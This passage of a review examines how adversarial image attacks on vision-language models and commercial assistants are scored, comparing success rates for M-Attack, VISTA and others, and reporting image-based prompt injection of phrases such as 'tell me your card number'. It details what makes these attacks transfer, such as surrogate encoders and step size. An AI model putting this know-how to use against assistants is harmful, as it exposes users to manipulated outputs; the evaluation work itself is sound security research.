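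| Injection: how much of the attacker's content appears | None; weak (a fragment on the same theme); partial (a variant, such as "account number" for "card number"); confirmed (the phrase itself, or nearly) |

Answer C would rate as substantial or complete disruption with no injection. The scale uses the clean answer as its baseline, so content that already appears there doesn't count as injection.

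Liu and Lao also measure disruption without a judge. A standard program finds the longest run of characters that the two answers share, repeats the search on either side of it, and computes

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2M}{T}$$

where $M$ is the number of matched characters and $T$ the total length of both answers. A similarity below 0.85 counts as disrupted. The program gives the same result every time but measures wording, so a correct answer in different words can count as disrupted.

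The table gives the results for each of the four victims.

| Victim | Pairs | Disrupted (wording) | Disrupted (judge: substantial or complete) | Any injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 2,205 | 100.0% | 79.2% | 0.91% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 735 | 100.0% | 56.2% | 0.95% |
| DeepSeek-VL-1.3B | 1,470 | 98.6% | 63.0% | 1.57% |
| BLIP-2 | 2,205 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.00% |
| All | 6,615 | 66.4% | 46.6% | 0.76% |

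Of the 50 pairs with any injection, the judge rated 31 as weak, 17 as partial and 2 as confirmed. Disruption was about 88 times as common as injection when measured by wording and 62 times as common by the judge's ratings. In one confirmed case, a model asked to extract the text from a screenshot of code described a web browser instead and printed the attacker's address. In a partial case where the target phrase was "tell me your card number", a model described a shipping bill as a payment receipt with an account number and a bank name. A small model might also invent such details without an attack. Scoring each answer against the six phrases that the attack didn't target would show how often this happens, without new answers from the victim models.

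The pooled rates depend on which victims they include. BLIP-2 supplied a third of the pairs and never changed its answer, so excluding it raises the disruption rates to 99.5% and 70.0%. Liu and Lao report that disruption by wording rose from 50.0% to 66.2% to 74.7% as they used two, three and four surrogates, and they attribute the rise to the additional surrogates. But they tested each set of images on the same models that had served as surrogates, so BLIP-2's share of the victims fell from a half to a third to a quarter. If every other victim were always disrupted, the pooled rates would be 50%, 67% and 75%, almost exactly what they found.

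They also write that the injections cluster on screenshots and documents. This is true of the clearest cases, but not of all 50 injections. The four screenshots and documents had 29 and the three ordinary photographs had 21, or about seven per image in both groups.

The gap between disrupting the answer and injecting the phrase is specific to this attack. Its signal passes through a second network, which Liu and Lao believe erases much of the phrase. Other attacks steer the answer much better. On GPT-5, MPCAttack removed the source from 99.2% of the captions and put the target into 88.0%.

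## How much the scorer moved reported success on commercial assistants

The title of the M-Attack paper claims a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. That figure is based on 100 images per model and a judge with a cut-off of 0.3. Li and colleagues also scored the attack by keywords, and across the judge and keyword scores, the four success rates on GPT-4o differ by up to 82 percentage points.

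| Victim | Judge, above 0.3 | KMR@1 | KMR@2 | KMR@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 82% | 54% | 13% |
| GPT-4.5 | 95% | 82% | 53% | 15% |
| o1 | 94% | 83% | 67% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 78% | 75% | 53% | 11% |
| Claude 3.7 | 37% | 30% | 16% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 | 29% | 31% | 18% | 3% |

### What each rate supports

The 95% success rate on GPT-4o means that, for 95 of 100 images, the judge rated GPT-4o's answer as sharing at least a general theme with GPT-4o's own caption of the target. It doesn't show that GPT-4o described the target 95 times. Only 82 answers contained any of the target's keywords, so at least 13 of the 95 contained none.

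At KMR@1, 82 answers mentioned something a person had listed for the target, a few of them probably by accident. KMR@2 is the best evidence that the victim described the target picture, and it supports that claim for about half of the images. At KMR@3, 13% of answers covered everything on the list, which even a perfect attack wouldn't always achieve.

On Claude 3.5, the judge and KMR@1 give similar success rates, 29% and 31%, and 18% of the answers reach KMR@2. M-Attack's success rate is no higher than 37% on either Claude model under any scorer in the table, so the claim in the title can't be extended to commercial assistants in general. Li and colleagues chose the step size, which is how far each update moves a pixel, partly for its results on Claude 3.5. With the step size they used elsewhere, the judge's success rate on Claude 3.5 is 26%.

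### Scorers that disagree about the better attack

The choice of scorer can also change which attack looks stronger. In Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's tests on GPT-5, VISTA-Victim leads M-Attack by one image under the judge but trails it by 24 points on KMR@2. Subtracting neighbouring keyword rates shows where the answers differ.

| Keywords matched on GPT-5 | VISTA-Victim | M-Attack |
|---|---|---|
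| None | 9 | 13 |
| Exactly one | 52 | 24 |
| Exactly two | 17 | 39 |
| All three | 22 | 24 |

About half of VISTA-Victim's answers matched a single keyword, while M-Attack's most often matched two. The average number of keywords matched, which is the sum of the three keyword rates, was 1.52 for VISTA-Victim and 1.74 for M-Attack. The pattern was the same on Gemini 3.5 Flash, where VISTA-Victim led 85% to 81% under the judge but trailed 29% to 55% on KMR@2.

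The judge's rubric may explain this, since an answer with the right main subject and little else can pass while matching only one keyword. One of Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's tests fits this explanation. They removed the part of VISTA that finds vulnerable image regions by questioning the victim model. On Gemini 3.5 Flash, the judge's rate fell only from 85% to 83%, but KMR@2 rose from 29% to 55%. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same change lowered the judge's rate from 70% to 19% and KMR@2 from 28% to 4%, so the component helps on that model by either measure.

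Some disagreements between scorers fade in a larger sample. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced M-Attack-V2, the later version of M-Attack. (Xiaohan Zhao also worked on the original M-Attack and is not the Zhao who led the AttackVLM paper.) GPT-6.1 Sol both rated similarity and matched keywords. With GPT-6.1 Sol also as the victim and 100 image pairs, M-Attack scored 40% under the judge and AnyAttack 19%, but their KMR@1 scores were 46% and 49%. With 1,000 pairs, the judge's rates were 26% for M-Attack and 23% for AnyAttack, and KMR@1 was 37% and 41%. Most of M-Attack's twofold lead under the judge on the 100 pairs had come from the choice of pairs.

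### One attack in four papers

M-Attack is the usual baseline in this literature, so several groups have run it. Each rate below is based on a judge's scores and the cut-off shown.

| Source | Victim | Images | Judge | Cut-off | M-Attack's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o | 100 | GPT-4o | 0.3 | 95% |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o | 1,000 | GPT-4o | 0.3 | 86.8% |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 100 | GPT-4o | 0.3 | 98% |
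| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | GPT-5 | 100 | GPT-4o | 0.3 | 96% |
| Yuan and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 1,000 | GPT-4o | 0.3 | 51.6% |
| Yuan and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 1,000 | GPT-4o | 0.5 | 24.0% |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 100 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.3 | 40% |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 1,000 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.3 | 28% |
| Li and colleagues | Claude 3.5 | 100 | GPT-4o | 0.3 | 29% |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | GPT-4o | 0.3 | 9.0% |
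| Yuan and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,000 | GPT-4o | 0.3 | 77.0% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,000 | GPT-4o | 0.5 | 42.1% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.3 | 85% |

Two groups report similar success rates for M-Attack on GPT-5. Their judge-based rates are 98% and 96%, and their three keyword rates are 89%, 65% and 25% in one paper and 87%, 63% and 24% in the other. This is good evidence that M-Attack's result on GPT-5 can be repeated. The two papers differ more on FOA-Attack, Jia and colleagues' method, whose KMR@2 on GPT-5 is 67% in Zhao and colleagues' test and 42% in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's.

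M-Attack's success rate is about 45 points lower on GPT-5.2 than on GPT-5, with the same judge and cut-off. The two groups used different image pairs and different numbers of images, and neither tested both models on the same pairs, so the newer model may not be the only cause. Raising the cut-off to 0.5 lowers the rate by a further 28 points on GPT-5.2 and by 35 points on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

In Li and colleagues' tests, attacks succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-4o and 29% on Claude 3.5. Zhao and colleagues later found Claude easier to attack, with success rates of 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 40% on GPT-6 Astra. Each paper used one judge and one cut-off for both companies' models, so the reversal comes from the models attacked or how each group prepared its images, not from the scorer.

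### What 100 images can show

Some of the differences in the table are sampling error, which Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy estimate with Wilson intervals. A 95% Wilson interval contains every true success rate that could plausibly have produced the observed one. For an observed rate $\hat p$ on $n$ images, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

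For M-Attack's 96 successes out of 100 on GPT-5, the centre is 0.943 and the half-width 0.041, so the interval runs from 90.2% to 98.4%. It extends further below 96% than above it because a true rate can't exceed 100%. M-Attack-V2 scored 100% on GPT-5 at low reasoning effort, and the interval for 100 successes out of 100 starts at 96.3%. The formula still gives a sensible interval when every attack succeeds, whereas the simpler textbook interval would have no width.

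Li and colleagues tested M-Attack and AnyAttack on 100 images and then on 1,000, so the intervals from the small sample can be checked against the results from the larger one.

| Attack and victim | 100 images | 95% interval | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack, GPT-4o | 95% | 88.8–97.8% | 86.8% |
| M-Attack, Gemini 2.0 | 78% | 68.9–85.0% | 76.3% |
| M-Attack, Claude 3.5 | 29% | 21.0–38.5% | 19.4% |
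| AnyAttack, GPT-4o | 42% | 32.8–51.8% | 41.9% |
| AnyAttack, Gemini 2.0 | 48% | 38.5–57.7% | 31.4% |
| AnyAttack, Claude 3.5 | 23% | 15.8–32.2% | 21.1% |

All six rates fell, three of them outside their intervals. If M-Attack's true rate on GPT-4o is 86.8%, a random set of 100 images would produce 95 or more successes less than 1% of the time. The 100 images may have been easier than average. Easier images would have raised all six rates together, so the six falls are not independent. The victim models may also have changed between the two runs.

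Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ran M-Attack-V2, M-Attack, FOA-Attack and AnyAttack on five victim models with 100 pairs and again with 1,000. The success rate was lower with 1,000 pairs in 16 of the 20 cases, and M-Attack's rate on Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 88% to 72%. Yuan and colleagues' 100-pair pilot came closer to their full result. FRA-Attack averaged 60.0% over three victim models in the pilot and 57.4% on the full 1,000 pairs, although the pilot rate on Claude Opus 4.6 was five points higher than the full rate.

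A Wilson interval describes uncertainty about one attack's rate, so it is a crude way to compare two attacks on the same images. An evaluator who has both sets of verdicts can look only at the images on which the attacks had different outcomes. For VISTA-Victim and M-Attack on GPT-5, there are at most seven such images. The interval also does not account for a judge's mistakes, a wrongly configured baseline or a change in the victim.

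### A gap that neither cut-off nor sampling explains

On Claude Sonnet 4.6, M-Attack's success rate at a cut-off of 0.3 is 77.0% (Wilson interval 74.3–79.5%) in Yuan and colleagues' paper and 9.0% (4.8–16.2%) in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's. FOA-Attack shows a similar gap between the two papers, at 82.2% and 20.0%.

The judge probably did not cause this difference. Both groups used GPT-4o with similar rubrics. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's judge readily accepted VISTA's answers on the same victim, and human raters mostly agreed with it there. Their keyword matcher, which does not use the victim's caption of the target, also gives M-Attack only 11% at KMR@1. M-Attack's images therefore seem to have actually failed in one laboratory and worked in the other.

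The table lists what else could differ and how far each group documents it.

| Possible cause | Yuan and colleagues | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | Could it explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption prompt | "Describe this image." | The same | No |
| Source images | 2017 attack competition | The same | Unlikely |
| Target images | MS-COCO validation set, drawn at random | MS-COCO | Unlikely |
| Image size | 224 × 224 pixels | The same | No |
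| Budget and steps | 16/255, 300 steps | The same | No |
| Step size | 1/255 for their own attack | Missing from the table of settings | Perhaps in part |
| M-Attack's surrogates | Three named CLIP encoders | "Ensemble" in the main results table | Yes |
| Model endpoint | The vendor's interface | Main set-up gives only the model's name | Possibly |

The step size matters proportionally more on Claude than on other models. In Li and colleagues' tests, cutting it from 0.75 to 0.25 lowered M-Attack's success rate from 29% to 7% on Claude 3.5 and from 94% to 71% on GPT-4o.

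The choice of surrogates could have an even larger effect. The encoders cut an image into square patches, and Li and colleagues' ensemble has one encoder with 32-pixel patches, CLIP ViT-B/32. When they left it out, M-Attack's success rate fell from 26% to 3% on Claude 3.5 but only from 95% to 91% on GPT-4o, and it rose slightly on Gemini 2.0, from 78% to 81%. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ran M-Attack-V2 with pairs of encoders. A pair with 32-pixel patches reached 70% on Claude 3.7, compared with 6% for a pair with 14-pixel patches, but the 14-pixel pair did better on GPT-4o (94% to 79%).

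M-Attack's results in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's paper fit this pattern, with 96% on GPT-5, 81% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 9% on Claude. VISTA uses eight surrogates, only one of which is a CLIP model with 32-pixel patches. If the M-Attack baseline ran on that ensemble, the other seven could have outweighed the encoder that matters most on Claude. This is a guess, which could be checked against the list of encoders used for the baseline.

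Image handling could also matter, because the perturbation is fragile. In Yuan and colleagues' tests on 100 pairs, at a cut-off of 0.5, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 21% of slightly blurred images against Claude Opus 4.6 and 5% against GPT-5.4, compared with 64.5% and 37.9% for unblurred images in the main test. JPEG compression made little difference. But if Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy had blurred every image, the attack on GPT-5 would have suffered too, and it reached 96% there. The cause would have to be specific to Claude's interface, such as resizing on Anthropic's side, and that would presumably have affected both groups.

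Reasoning settings explain almost none of the difference in reported success. Turning on extended thinking changed M-Attack's success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 9% to 10% in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's tests, and on Claude Opus 4.6 from 80.5% to 77.1% in tests by Yuan and colleagues.

Two of the three groups that tested M-Attack on recent Claude models found high rates, so the 9% looks like the outlier. If it is, VISTA's main advantage is in doubt. VISTA-Victim's 70% on Claude is far above the rate Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured for FOA-Attack but below the 82.2% that Yuan and colleagues measured for the same attack. Either group could easily check the 9% by sending both sets of M-Attack images to the same Claude model on the same day and scoring the answers with one judge.

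### Success rates on the latest assistants

The most recent results against GPT-6-generation models come from Zhao and colleagues, who used GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge with a cut-off of 0.3. The table gives M-Attack-V2's rates. For the third column, they added two non-CLIP surrogates, InternVL3-1B and DINOv2.

| Victim | 100 pairs | 1,000 pairs | 100 pairs, two more surrogates | 100 pairs, all keywords matched |
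|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 60% | 53% | 73% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61% | 52% | 75% | 16% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 76% | 61% | 83% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | not tested | 99% | 48% |
| Grok 4.7 | 98% | 97% | 99% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95% | 88% | 99% | 35% |

The abstract's rates for the two strongest GPT models, 60% and 61%, are for 100 pairs. The last column uses the original four-encoder ensemble. By the measure in that column, the attack carried over the whole target scene in about half of the answers from Claude and Grok, and in a fifth or fewer from the GPT models.

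Success rates for the same setting can differ even within one paper. Zhao and colleagues ran M-Attack-V2 with nominally the same settings in their main comparison, in a test of perturbation budgets and in a test of step sizes. The three success rates were 76%, 58% and 72% on GPT-6 Luna; 60%, 68% and 69% on GPT-6 Astra; and 61%, 64% and 69% on GPT-6.1 Sol. The victim models answered with some randomness, which would move the rates a little, but the 18-point gap on Luna is large and exceeds many of the leads that papers in this field report.

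Shahgir and colleagues reported success rates of 50.7% on Gemini 4 Argon and 72.1% on Claude Opus 5.5, using a different judge, Qwen3.8-27B, and a cut-off of 0.5. The only model both groups attacked was GPT-6.1 Sol, where the reported success rates on 1,000 images were 52% for M-Attack-V2 and 36.8% for Shahgir and colleagues' attack.

Until someone scores both attacks in the same way, either could be the stronger one. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, between 53% and 59% of M-Attack-V2's successes on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 still counted when the cut-off rose from 0.3 to 0.5. If the same share held on GPT-6.1 Sol, its 52% success rate there would fall to between 28% and 31%, below the other attack's rate. The two evaluations also used different captions, image pairs and judges, and a change of judge alone can move a rate by ten points or more.

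GPT-6.1 Sol also judged its own answers in Zhao and colleagues' tests, but there is no clear sign that it favoured them. M-Attack-V2 scored 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 60% on GPT-6 Astra. AttackVLM scored 3% or below on both.

### What a repeat would need

Many of the gaps above would be easy to investigate if the experimenters had kept the right records. The altered images matter most, because anyone who has them can use them without reproducing the surrogates, step sizes and random crops that made them. Li and colleagues published theirs. For their 1,000-pair test, Zhao and colleagues used the images released with FOA-Attack, so those rates don't depend on how well they could rebuild the attack.

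SGHA-Attack uses extra pictures from an image generator to steer the altered image, but those pictures were not released. Zhao and colleagues ran the official code with its built-in fallback instead and measured success rates of 1% to 4% on six commercial assistants. The attack may be weak against these models, or it may need the missing pictures.

Matching each source image to the right target matters just as much. Zhao and colleagues found that the code for SSA-CWA, an older attack, reads its input files in alphabetical order, so they scored each output against the target it was made for. An evaluator who missed this would compare many answers with the wrong targets and record failures even where the attack had worked.

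Yuan and colleagues compared FRA-Attack with a reduced version of M-Attack-V2. They switched off the retrieval of extra target images, one of the main additions in M-Attack-V2, and used three surrogates where Zhao and colleagues used four. Switching off retrieval was reasonable, since the extra images give the attacker information that the other methods lack. But the full version might have narrowed FRA-Attack's 12.3-point lead on Claude Opus 4.6.

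Anyone reporting keyword rates needs to keep the keyword lists. Zhao and colleagues describe the human style of list as one to four everyday words per target. They had GPT-6 Astra write the lists for 900 of their 1,000 targets. On the 100 targets that people had also labelled, the human and model lists gave the same verdict for 92% of answers at the loosest level, 87% at the middle level and 93% at the strictest. The overall rates differed by up to nine points, so a reader needs to know who wrote the keywords before comparing two attacks whose rates are closer than that.

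The victim model is the hardest part to preserve. Zhao and colleagues warn that success rates may shift as providers update their models. They record the reasoning effort, the sampling settings and the judge for each group of victims. Yuan and colleagues say that their appendix lists the interfaces they queried, but it mentions only "the corresponding vendor APIs". They promise to release their code and the results for each random seed. An exact model identifier and the date of each query would also help later readers tell whether a result changed because of the victim or the method.
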